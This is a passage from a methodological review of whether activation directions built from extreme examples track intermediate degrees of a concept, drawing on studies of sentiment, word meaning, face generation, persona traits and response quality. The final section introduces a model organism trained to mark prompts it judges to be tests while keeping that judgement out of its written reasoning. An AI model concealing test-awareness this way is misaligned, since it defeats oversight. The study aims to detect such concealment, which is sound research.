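| Mild praise, emphatic wording | (0.25, 2) | 4.25 | 0.85 |
| Full praise, emphatic wording | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |

The mildly approving text with emphatic wording scores more than five times as high as the strongly approving one. The extreme examples can't reveal this problem, because praise and emphasis always occur together in them. The direction (1, 0), which ignores emphasis, would separate the two groups as well as (0, 1), which ignores praise. Distinguishing the two features would require strongly approving texts with plain wording or mildly approving texts with emphatic wording, and adding them would also change the direction.

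The average scores may be in the right order even when the score mostly measures whether a text is extreme. For example, if emphatic wording appears only above degree 0.8, the average score rises slowly from 0 to 0.16 over the first four fifths of the scale, then from 0.16 to 1 over the last fifth.

If both extremes are equally emphatic, for example because the negative texts are furious complaints, the subtraction cancels the emphasis. The direction is most likely to include an extra feature such as emphasis when only one extreme has it, as when a vivid example is compared with a bland one.

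Singh found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, "0" lay far from the digits 1 to 9 on the first principal component, perhaps because people use zero so differently. A direction from 0 to 9 would include whatever sets zero apart. If that part of the difference is large enough, the digits 1 to 9 would all score close to the top, with little difference between their scores to show their order.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) measures how much an incidental change in wording can contribute to the difference between two activations. Tuomi subtracts the activation of one prompt from that of another in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and converts the result into the words it favours. The difference between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" favours words about food. Putting the first word of the second prompt in lower case reduced the cosine similarity between the difference and a reference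 direction for the same contrast from 0.85 to 0.64. The capital letter alone produced a difference 40 units long, compared with about 68 for the contrast between hot and cold. Another test compared a prompt about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. The difference at the first layer was about ten times as long when the prompts ended in different synonyms, "dull" and "boring", as when both ended in the same word.

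Tuomi subtracted one prompt from another, so other differences between the two could not average out. The paper proposes comparing the target with several baselines that share the intended contrast but differ in other respects, such as "hot dog" with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog", and averaging the differences. Taking the mean difference over hundreds of examples has a similar effect. Averaging removes features that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any feature that accompanies the concept in every pair, which is the problem in the praise example.

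Including intermediate examples does not fully solve the problem either. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages and every level from beginner to advanced. Average agreement with the assigned levels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections. It fell to 0.379 on collections that the probes had not been trained on, only 0.043 above a baseline that used essay, sentence and word length. Topic, language and type of task differed between the collections along with proficiency, and the probes had relied on them. Intermediate examples help with this problem only if the concept varies independently of such features.

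### Where neutral texts lie

Some texts, such as "The film lasts two hours", don't belong on a scale from one extreme to the other, although the examples so far have placed every input on one.

Suppose the first number in an activation tracks whether an opinion is favourable and the second tracks how much opinion the text expresses. The table scores five texts on two directions. One direction is the positive text's activation minus the negative text's, which gives (2, 0), and the other is the positive text's activation minus the purely factual text's, which gives (1, 1).

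| Text | Activation | Score, positive minus negative | Score, positive minus factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was wonderful." | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| "The film was awful." | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| "The acting was wonderful and the plot was awful." | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| "I had no strong feelings about the film." | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| "The film lasts two hours." | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On the first direction, the mixed review, the indifferent viewer and the statement about running time all score 0, so the score alone can't distinguish them. The second direction separates them, but it gives the awful film the same score as the running time. Neither direction is wrong, but they measure different things even though both would be called a sentiment direction.

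*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* compares these choices in real models. For this study, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote matched sentences on 24 topics for sentiment, and did the same for political stance and expressions of depression. Each sentiment topic had a positive sentence, a negative sentence and two neutral ones. The "descriptive neutral" sentence reported a fact, such as watching a film in the evening, while the "attitudinal neutral" sentence stated that the speaker had no strong feelings.

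The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from some of the topics, then measured how well it carried over to the rest. The table gives the percentage of the squared length of a new topic's difference that lies along this direction. A score of 100 means the new difference is parallel to the direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular.

| Comparison | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B | OLMo 7B |
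|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive with negative | 41 | 35 | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| Positive with descriptive neutral | 37 | 42 | 66 | 53 | 11 |
| Positive with attitudinal neutral | 76 | 80 | 93 | 88 | 17 |
| Left with right | 6 | 9 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Left with descriptive neutral | 65 | 57 | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| Left with undecided | 64 | 57 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

If the neutral sentences lay halfway between the positive and negative ones on every topic, the difference between positive and neutral would point the same way as the difference between positive and negative and be half as long. The first three rows would then be identical, and so would the last three. Many of the uncertainty intervals are wide, but the gaps between rows within each group are often far larger. In Llama, the angle between a new topic's difference and the direction was roughly 60 degrees when the comparison was with negative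 sentences and roughly 20 degrees when it was with attitudinal neutral ones. This is good evidence that neutral sentences lie off the line between the two poles, at least within individual topics, but it is indirect because the percentages don't show where the neutral sentences would score.

A high percentage also doesn't mean that a direction measures the concept better. The undecided sentences may use much the same phrase about having no settled preference for every policy, while the left and right sentences name different measures for each one. A direction can carry over well because it picks up the repeated phrase. The results for depression fit this explanation. In all five models, the comparison that carried over best was with sentences that explicitly deny the symptom, such as "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal". These sentences could differ from the depressed ones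 in much the same way on every topic simply because they contain a negation.

Researchers can miss all of this if they test a direction only on the poles. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which pole a sentence belonged to. In 25 of 30 comparisons, a single direction based on the difference between the two means, adjusted for the spread within each pole, did better than a representation with twenty directions. One direction was usually enough to tell positive from negative, even though the neutral comparisons indicate that it doesn't describe how the sentences in between are arranged.

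Researchers could check an activation's score along the line between the two poles by also measuring how far the activation lies from that line. In the film example, the mixed review is on the line, the indifferent viewer is half a unit away and the running time is a full unit away, so the distance separates texts that the score does not. But real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a text can be far from the line because of its topic, length or style. Researchers can interpret the distance only after measuring it on texts they already know to be neutral, mixed or unrelated to the concept.

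## Ordering words and images between two opposites

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups in effect tested the order condition on single words and computer-generated faces. They built a direction from the two ends of a scale, then scored items from the whole range.

### Nouns between small and big

A word embedding is a table with one vector for each word, learned from how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text. Unlike an activation in a language model, a word's vector is the same in every sentence. *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) used an embedding called GloVe to test whether the line from "small" to "big" orders animals by size. The main results here are from the published version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022).

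The researchers represented each end of a scale by three adjectives, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They subtracted each word at one end from each word at the other and averaged the nine differences, which gives the mean-difference direction. They then computed each noun's projection score.

The nouns came from nine categories, such as animals, cities, sports and professions, most with 50 members. The researchers matched the categories with 17 properties, for example sports with danger. For each pairing, 25 people rated every noun on a slider from 0 to 100, its ends labeled with the same adjectives used to define the direction. The researchers dropped four of the original 56 pairings, including clothing by size, because agreement between raters was too low.

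This is a fair test of a direction built only from extreme examples, because the researchers didn't use the ratings to compute the direction, and in most categories they chose the most frequent nouns regardless of where they fell between the two opposites.

Across the remaining 52 pairings, the median correlation between projection scores and average ratings was 0.47, and the middle half of the pairings ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. In the median pairing, the scores put 65% of noun pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% for a random order. Both measures were significantly better than chance in 32 of the 52.

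The worst results came from ordering cities by cost, with a correlation of −0.15, and professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors, with −0.12. Ordering by danger or gender worked in every category the researchers tried, but ordering by intelligence worked only in some. Grand and colleagues suggest that writers may mention some properties rarely, or describe them in inconsistent words, leaving an embedding little to learn from.

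Disagreement between raters explains little of the shortfall. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the average ratings of the halves had a median correlation of 0.94. Adjusting for this disagreement raised the median correlation between the scores and the ratings only to 0.52, so the scores accounted for about 27% of the variance in the ratings.

The best result, a correlation of 0.94 for first names by gender, is little evidence that the method can capture finer degrees of difference. The researchers had chosen 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones. A score that put these three groups in the right order, but ranked the names within each group at random, would order 83% of the pairs correctly. The actual score ordered 87% correctly.

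The direction also depends on the choice of adjectives. In the 2018 version, Grand and colleagues compared each of the nine lines for a property with the average of the other eight, half of which share a word with it. The mean cosine similarity was only 0.533, an angle of 57 degrees. Lines for different properties were much further apart, with a mean of 0.095. The method also needed both ends of the scale. When they used only the vectors for one end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation with the ratings fell to 0.06.

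### Removing the whales and the mice

A few extreme nouns could produce a high correlation even if the scores ranked everything else badly. To check this, Grand and colleagues removed the highest-rated and lowest-rated nouns from the 32 successful pairings, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the correlation between the two halves of the raters fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that extreme nouns help only to the extent that people agree more about them.

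The narrower range of degrees is enough to explain both declines. Removing the top and bottom tenth of a normal distribution leaves 44% of its variance. The earlier formula for extreme groups also applies to a narrowed range. With *k* = 0.44, it lowers a correlation of 0.61 to 0.45 and one of 0.95 to 0.90, both close to the measured values. The scores therefore seem to follow degree about as well among the moderate nouns as over the whole range, at least in the pairings where the method works. This calculation is rough because the real ratings may not be normally distributed and some categories had fewer than 50 nouns.

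This is good evidence that a direction between two extremes can carry information about the middle, but the relationship is loose. Even in the successful pairings, the scores put about a third of the pairs of nouns in the wrong order with the ten most extreme nouns removed.

### The same test on newer models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, ran a similar test on the embedding matrix of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. This matrix is the table that gives each token its vector before the first layer. For each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, they took the differences between the words in ten pairs of antonyms, scaled them to the same length, and averaged them. They then compared the scores of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people, about 24 of whom rated each word on each scale.

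The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale and the model. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave moderately weaker results. These correlations are not clearly better than GloVe's, although the two studies are hard to compare. Kozlowski and colleagues scored all categories of words together instead of one at a time, and they left out some scales, including liberal to conservative, because the ratings varied too much.

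Their results also show why a correlation with ratings is weak evidence that a direction captures only its intended concept. People who rate a word as soft tend to rate it as kind too, and the directions overlap similarly. Across pairs of scales, the cosine similarity between the two directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the human ratings. Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the scores on all 28 scales. The first component ran roughly from bad to good, so a word may score high on kindness mainly because it is pleasant.

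Kozlowski and colleagues regard this overlap as a real part of meaning. When they applied whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between the dimensions of the embedding, the average correlation with the ratings fell by about 20%. The shared part of the directions evidently helps to predict ratings, but it would do so even if a direction could not distinguish kindness from pleasantness, because the two ratings usually agree. Words that people rate as pleasant but not kind would test that distinction better.

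The overlap also affects the model's answers. When the researchers moved a word's vector along one direction, the model's judgements of the word on other scales also changed, and changed more on scales with similar directions. In the smallest model, the average change for the most similar directions was about 10 percentage points.

The embedding matrix contains no information about the sentence a word appears in. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the design to activations inside Llama and Qwen3 models, using 360 words and 32 scales. The choice of layer matters because the structure of word meanings becomes clear at different depths in small and large models.

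### From good to perfect

Adjectives allow a different test because many of them already form a scale, such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous". Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020) describe an early example in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*. In 2013, Kim and de Marneffe examined a small set of such words and found that the midpoint between the vectors for "furious" and "happy" lay close to the vector for "unhappy", a word from the middle of the scale.

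Garí Soler and Apidianaki looked for a single direction of intensity that would work on many scales. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, which computes a different vector for a word in each sentence. To keep the context constant, they put every adjective on a scale into the same ten sentences. They then subtracted the vector of a mild adjective from that of an extreme one and averaged the differences over the sentences. They ranked the adjectives on other scales by their cosine similarity to this average. The direction runs from a mild word to an extreme one rather than between opposites, so the test covers only degrees on one side of neutral.

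A single pair, "awesome" minus "good", correctly ordered 65% of adjective pairs in the DeMelo collection and 71% in the Crowd collection. A baseline that used only word frequency, treating the rarer word as the more intense, correctly ordered 58% of the pairs in DeMelo and 61% in Crowd without any information about meaning.

A second study, *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021), used "perfect" minus "good" and its translations. The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly in DeMelo and in a smaller collection, Wilkinson. Each model is a version of BERT trained on one language.

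| Language | DeMelo, intensity vector | DeMelo, word frequency | Wilkinson, intensity vector | Wilkinson, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.1 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 75.4 |
| French | 61.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 56.7 |
| Spanish | 65.8 | 58.5 | 81.4 | 57.6 |
| Greek | 56.4 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 67.6 |

The vector beat word frequency in English and Spanish, barely beat it on the French version of DeMelo, and lost to it on both Greek collections. The comparison favours the vector somewhat, because its figures are for whichever layer of the model did best. The English version of Wilkinson has only 61 pairs, so the vector's ten-point advantage there amounts to six pairs.

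The strength of the baseline also makes it less clear what the direction measures. Mild adjectives are usually more common than extreme ones. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that the mildest word was more frequent than the most extreme word on 75% of the English scales they checked. In the text collection they used for counting, "good" occurs 276 million times and "awesome" 10 million times. Subtracting the vector for "good" from the vector for "awesome" therefore gives a direction from common to rare as well as from mild to intense, just as the extreme examples of praise in the previous section combined praise with emphatic wording. If a model's vectors reflect how common a word is, the direction could order many scales correctly by rarity alone.

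Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the vector beat the frequency baseline by 24 points on the Spanish Wilkinson scales, and a ranking by rarity alone should not do that. But these accuracies can't show how much of the rest is due to intensity. A cleaner test would use only pairs of adjectives with similar frequencies, or scales on which the more intense word is more common.

A practical test gave a similarly mixed result. If someone asks "Was it a good ad?" and hears "It was a great ad", the answer is yes, because "great" is at least as strong as "good". On 123 such exchanges, the "awesome" minus "good" vector gave the right answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% for word frequency. But always answering yes was right 69.1% of the time, just three fewer exchanges than the vector.

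The 2021 study also tested words that have no degree of intensity, such as "wooden" and "chemical". Like the statement about a film's running time, they don't belong on the scale being measured. If the intensity vector had a meaningful zero, these words should score close to it, while words such as "awful" and "dim" should score further away on either side. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used this distance to separate 443 adjectives with degrees from 443 without. Accuracy on held-out words was 54.9%, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used BERT's whole vector reached 94.6%. BERT's vectors therefore contain information about whether a word has degrees, but the score along this one direction hardly reflects it.

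### Faces from the top and bottom 2%

The clearest comparison between extreme and ordinary examples comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) that creates faces turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. A direction in the space of latent codes can be used like a direction in activation space.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces with a network called PGGAN. A separate image classifier scored each face for five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They trained a linear SVM on the latent codes of 70% of these faces and kept the other 30% for testing.

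They chose the extremes because the classifier might be wrong about ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people. Unlike the researchers behind the high-stakes probes, they also tested the result on the faces they had left out. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a later version, makes clear that this larger test set consisted of the other 480,000 faces.

| Attribute | Accuracy on held-out extremes (%) | Accuracy on the other 480,000 faces (%) | Wrong labels needed to explain the drop (%) |
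|---|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0 | 90.3 | 10 |
| Smile | 96.9 | 78.5 | 20 |
| Age | 97.9 | 75.3 | 24 |
| Gender | 98.7 | 84.2 | 15 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 80.1 | 17 |

Shen and colleagues took these accuracies as evidence that a flat boundary separates the two groups well. But the error rate for age rose from about one face in 50 to one in four.

Some of this increase may not come from the direction itself, because the "correct" answers for the 480,000 faces came from the same image classifier. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many of the classifier's labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole increase, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the SVM. For age, it would have to mislabel almost a quarter of the faces. This is possible, since it had to call every face either young or old, but for many middle-aged faces neither label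 is really wrong. Estimating age in years would avoid this problem.

The labels for eyeglasses look doubtful for another reason. Shen and colleagues report that the SVM boundaries passed close to the centre of the latent space, so each one divides random faces roughly in half. The SVM and the classifier could then agree on 80.1% of faces only if the classifier labelled at least 30% of all the faces as wearing glasses. But the researchers describe faces with glasses as rare. Either the boundary for glasses was further from the centre than they suggest, or the classifier labelled many faces without glasses as wearing them.

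Even so, the drop doesn't require any wrong labels. Suppose that age and projection score follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*, and that we split both at their midpoints. They then agree on which side a face belongs with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An agreement of about 75% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7. A direction with that correlation would correctly sort about 99% of the faces in the top and bottom 2%, slightly more than the 97.9% the SVM achieved. So a moderately good direction would produce a gap at least as large as the real one even with perfect labels. Ordinary faces are closer to the boundary, where a small error in the score can put a face on the wrong side.

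StyleGAN, another generator, converts each latent code into a second code and builds the image from that. In the 2020 version, directions in both spaces separated the extremes well, but on the remaining faces, those in the first space did poorly and those in the second did much better. Shen and colleagues suggest that the image classifier's errors on ambiguous faces may explain the first space's poor results. But both codes belong to the same image, so wrong labels should lower the accuracy in both spaces and can't explain why the first did worse. At least part of the shortfall must therefore come from how the codes are arranged in the first space.

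None of these accuracies shows whether the scores order middle-aged faces correctly, because each face only had to fall on the correct side of a boundary. The age direction also may not measure only age. In PGGAN, it had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the direction for male faces and 0.38 with the direction for eyeglasses. The older faces were more often male and wore glasses more often, so selecting the extremes of age also selected for gender and glasses. A middle-aged man with glasses could therefore get a higher age score than an older woman without them.

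## Reading intermediate degrees from language model activations

Researchers need inputs whose degree they already know to test a direction on intermediate degrees. Grand and colleagues asked people to rate each noun. Researchers who work with language model activations have also used methods that take less human effort, such as prompting a model to express a trait at a stated strength or having a second language model grade each text. These methods can assign different degrees to the same text, so a direction may seem accurate when tested with one method and inaccurate with another.

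### Five levels of a trait

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool that shows people what personality to expect from a chatbot before they talk to it. The user writes a system prompt, and the tool runs it through a small Llama model and projects the activation at the last token onto directions for eight traits, including empathy, formality and toxicity.

Each direction is a mean difference between responses to opposed system prompts, much as in *Persona Vectors*. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept responses to trait prompts that scored above 50 and responses to opposite prompts that scored below 50. This filter is far looser than the one for the high-stakes probes. It keeps a response to a trait prompt that scored 55, for example, so the directions were not built strictly from clear examples, although the opposed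 prompts probably produced few moderate responses.

To test the directions, the researchers asked Claude Haiku to write system prompts that would express each trait at levels 1 to 5, and collected five prompts per level. They then fitted a straight line to the projection scores against the requested level. The line accounted for 73 to 90% of the variance for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

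With only 25 prompts per trait, these figures are rough. A standard 95% confidence interval around the 34% runs from about 6% to 63%. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the highest average *R*² on these same prompts.

The scores clearly rise with the requested level for most traits, but the high percentages depend a good deal on levels 1 and 5. Without those two levels, the variance in level would be a third as large. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, then by the earlier formula for a changed range, an *R*² of 0.90 would fall to 0.75, one of 0.73 to 0.47, and one of 0.34 to 0.15.

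The straight line is an assumption. The table shows the *R*² that several patterns would produce if every prompt at a level received the same score.

| Pattern | Scores at levels 1 to 5 | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.00 |
| 180-degree arc | 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 1 | 0.98 |
| Low, middle and high only | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| 270-degree arc | 0, −0.15, 0.5, 1.15, 1 | 0.81 |
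| Two groups, split above level 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Only level 5 stands out | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

A score that only sorts prompts into low, middle and high reaches an *R*² of 0.90, the best figure in the study. The 270-degree arc reaches 0.81 even though it reverses levels 1 and 2 and levels 4 and 5. Scatter among prompts at the same level can only lower these values, so an *R*² of 0.90 makes a path as disordered as that arc unlikely, but an *R*² of 0.73 does not. The average score at each level shows order and spacing more clearly than *R*² does.

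The levels in this test are the ones the researchers requested from Haiku, not ratings by people or by a judge. Haiku may have written some level-2 prompts that ask for as much empathy as its level-3 prompts, which would lower *R*² even if the direction measured empathy accurately. It may also have marked the levels with stock words such as "slightly" and "extremely", and the scores could depend on those words. A prompt for empathy at level 1 out of 5 might ask for cold replies or just for neutral ones. If it asks for neutral ones, the test covers only half of the range between the two poles.

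The tool displays any score above 0 on the empathy direction as "empathetic" and any score below 0 as "unempathetic", but the regression does not test that threshold. The tool also stretches the two sides by different factors so that each ends at 1. The researchers did not check whether each set of graded prompts moved the scores for other traits. They did find that shorter prompts received larger scores than longer prompts with equivalent content. The graded prompts were all meant to have three sentences, so length can't have affected that test much, but it could affect the scores users see, because they write prompts of many lengths.

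### A middle prompt without a middle degree

A prompt's wording can also be a poor predictor of how strongly the response shows a trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B from its responses to moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. They then had the model play six economics games, including the dictator game, in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. They ran the games with instructions that encouraged altruism, with instructions that discouraged it, and with neither, and projected the average activation of each response onto the direction.

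The responses without an instruction scored about the same as the responses to discouraging instructions, rather than in the middle. A researcher who treated the three kinds of instruction as three degrees of altruism would conclude that the direction gives nearly the same score to everything in the lower half of the scale.

But a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, also gave these two groups similar altruism ratings. With no instruction, the model gave away an average of only $15 of its $100 in the dictator game. The responses may therefore have contained little altruism. If so, the direction measured the degree of altruism correctly, and the labels taken from the instructions were wrong.

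Sun and Zhang offer a second explanation, that selfishness and altruism lie on different directions, so making the model more selfish does not lower its altruism score. The judge's ratings can't rule this out, because they measure how strongly a response shows altruism, from 0 to 100. An indifferent response and a selfish one may both belong near 0 on that scale.

When a test pools several kinds of instruction, a high correlation can come entirely from differences between the kinds, a problem that comparisons within one kind avoid. In the games, the encouraging instructions raised altruism ratings more in some games than in others, and the games with higher ratings also had larger projections. Every game used the same kind of instruction, so the instructions can't explain this pattern, but the text of the games could, and there are only six games. This is modest evidence that the direction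 gets the order right, and it isn't evidence about whether the spacing is right.

### Good, bad and the grades in between

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two labels and compared the probes' outputs with ratings on a five-point scale, some of them given by people. They gave a judge model a question, a response and a request to evaluate the response, and took the model's activation at the position where it would begin its answer. The probe's input therefore reflects the model's evaluation of the text as well as the text itself.

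The training labels are only "good" and "bad". One version uses pairs of responses from a collection called Tülu, with the preferred response labelled good and the other bad. In the other version, strong language models wrote the good responses and weaker ones wrote the bad. Neither version contains only clear extremes, because the worse of two excellent answers counts as bad. The probes varied considerably between training runs, and the researchers found that a clearer difference between good and bad examples helped.

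The correlation between probe scores and ratings, averaged over seven sets of ratings, was 0.39 to 0.48, depending on the judge model and the training data. The table shows the correlation for each set for one probe, which used activations from the language model Phi-4 and labels from Tülu. The last column is for the scores that Phi-4 gave when the researchers asked it to rate each response on a ten-point scale.

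| Set of ratings | Correlation, probe | Correlation, direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench, rated by people | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| BiGGen Bench, rated by GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| FLASK, rated by people | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| FLASK, rated by GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MT-Bench | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-Eval | 0.15 | 0.44 |

On both BiGGen sets and on UltraFeedback, the probe did at least as well as the direct ratings. UltraFeedback is the most informative of the three, because the researchers kept only responses that had lost a comparison, all of which would be "bad" under the rule used to label the training data. The probe's scores still correlated with the grades of these responses at 0.74. Two labels can evidently be enough to find a direction that tracks degree well within one of the two classes.

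On the other four sets, the same probe did much worse than the direct ratings, and on Vicuna-Eval its scores were almost unrelated to the grades. Girrbach and colleagues suspect the cause is the training objective, which pushes a probe's outputs towards the two extremes. That could distort the spacing between scores and so weaken a linear correlation. But the same probe produced all seven results in the table, so its objective alone can't explain why the correlation is 0.74 on one set and 0.15 on another.

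Pushing scores outwards also leaves their order unchanged, so it can't explain errors in order. To test order, the researchers collected responses from 22 language models to each of 1,000 Tülu prompts and had GPT-5-Mini rank the responses to each prompt. The rank correlation between its rankings and the probes' was 0.33 to 0.46. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings put about 61 to 66% of pairs in the same order. Direct ratings by the same judge models on a ten-point scale did no better overall, with rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.40.

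The same probes had picked the preferred response in 83 to 89% of Tülu pairs. The researchers had excluded ties from those comparisons, whereas a full ranking of 22 responses includes many pairs of similar quality. The drop in accuracy so resembles the one for faces, where the direction did worse on ordinary examples than on extremes. Some of the drop may come from using a different judge, since GPT-5-Mini did not supply the original preferences.

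On BiGGen Bench, the probe agreed much more closely with GPT-4's grades than with people's. Phi-4's direct ratings did too, which suggests that the gap comes more from the grades than from the probe. People may grade less consistently, or GPT-4 and Phi-4 may rate responses in similar ways. The set graded by people is also far smaller and may contain a different mix of responses.

Asking a model a yes-or-no question has a similar weakness to training a probe on two labels. When the researchers asked judge models only whether a response was good, the probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1. For Phi-4, these probabilities correlated at 0.52 on average with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for its direct ratings. The experiments don't establish a score at which a response becomes good. They also don't isolate any single quality, since "good" in these prompts covers helpfulness, accuracy,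 safety and other qualities.

### When two measures disagree

Scores along a direction may also not match another measure of the same state, and then it is hard to tell which is wrong. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight language models over 100 conversations each. They computed each direction from responses to two opposed system prompts, such as one telling the model to be profoundly happy and another profoundly sad. After every reply, they also asked the model to rate its own state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before the conversation continued.

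The directions passed two checks. In the first, the researchers told the models to respond either in "the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, and did the same for the other three states. The average scores were in the right order for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. In the second, they steered one response towards each pole and asked another language model which response was happier, or the equivalent for the other states. It chose correctly in 63 to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state.

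Both checks compare one pole with the other. The second is partly graded, because the judge's accuracy rose with the steering coefficient in 30 of the 32 combinations. But the researchers steered the two responses in opposite directions, so a larger coefficient moves them further apart. The result shows that larger differences are easier to notice, but this doesn't establish that the scores place moderately happy replies correctly.

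In ordinary conversations, the scores and the self-ratings were only weakly related. Averaged over the models, a reply that scored one standard deviation higher came with a self-rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for the conversation turn. For happiness, interest and focus, the scores fell over the ten turns while the self-ratings rose.

Suppose that the score *s* and the self-rating *r* both depend on the true state *t* in a straight line, and that their errors are independent. Then their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with the truth:

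$$\rho_{sr} = \rho_{st} \cdot \rho_{rt}$$

The pole checks don't show why the correlation between the score and the self-rating is 0.11. One measure could be perfect while the other has a correlation of 0.11 with the truth, or each could have a correlation of 0.33 with the truth.

There is some evidence against each measure. For impulsivity, the median gap across models between replies written under the two opposed instructions was only about 2 standard deviations of the ordinary scores. If the ordinary scores are normally distributed, at least 32% of them lie beyond the average for one pole or the other. It is hard to believe that so many ordinary replies were more extreme than typical replies written to be as impulsive or as deliberate as possible. The scores probably also reflect other things, such as the topic.

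The self-ratings look doubtful for different reasons. A model's rating of its own state was almost as closely related to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant", meaning itself in the third person. Asking for a rating also changed the activations that the rating was meant to reflect. The score just after the question differed from the score at the start of an ordinary next reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply had just as large an effect.

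Self-ratings agreed better with scores taken after the question, with associations of 0.09 to 0.33. This doesn't show that the directions are valid, because the model produces its rating from the same activations, which may already represent the number it is about to give. Even with these later scores, a self-rating followed the direction for its own state more closely than the direction for any of the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. This lack of specificity could again come from the ratings, the directions or both.

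A third measure could help show whether the scores or the self-ratings are less accurate. Suppose people rated how happy each ordinary reply was, and their ratings correlated at 0.6 with the scores and 0.1 with the self-ratings. If the errors of all three measures are independent, the formula gives a correlation with the truth of 0.81 for the scores and 0.14 for the self-ratings. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.1 would swap these two results.

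The calculation works only if all three measure the same thing. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their directions may capture the emotion a reply expresses rather than an internal state. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues' (2026) finding that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's. So when a model comforts an unhappy user, its score might reflect the user's unhappiness.

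The user study in *Neural Transparency* has the same problem. Karny and colleagues had 80 people design a chatbot for emotional support and predict, from 0 to 10, where it would fall between the poles of each trait. The predictions differed significantly from the projection scores on 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse, and the researchers concluded that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. This conclusion assumes that the scores are correct, including their zero and their unit. The top of the scale is the highest score among prompts written to show a trait as strongly as possible, some of them only one sentence long. Because short prompts receive larger scores, a longer prompt could score well below the top even if it asked for just as much empathy, and a person who predicted an 8 might still have been right about the chatbot.

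### Weak degree or changed context

A direction can fail on intermediate cases because the concept is only weakly present or because the test cases differ from the training examples in some other way. A study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, lets us compare these explanations.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its written reasoning. The sign's presence or absence gives every prompt a label. The researchers then checked whether directions could predict the sign before the model produced it. Four of the directions were mean differences between prompts that presented the situation as an evaluation and prompts that presented it as real use.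 The prompts used for this check didn't state which it was, so the model had to infer the situation from their content.

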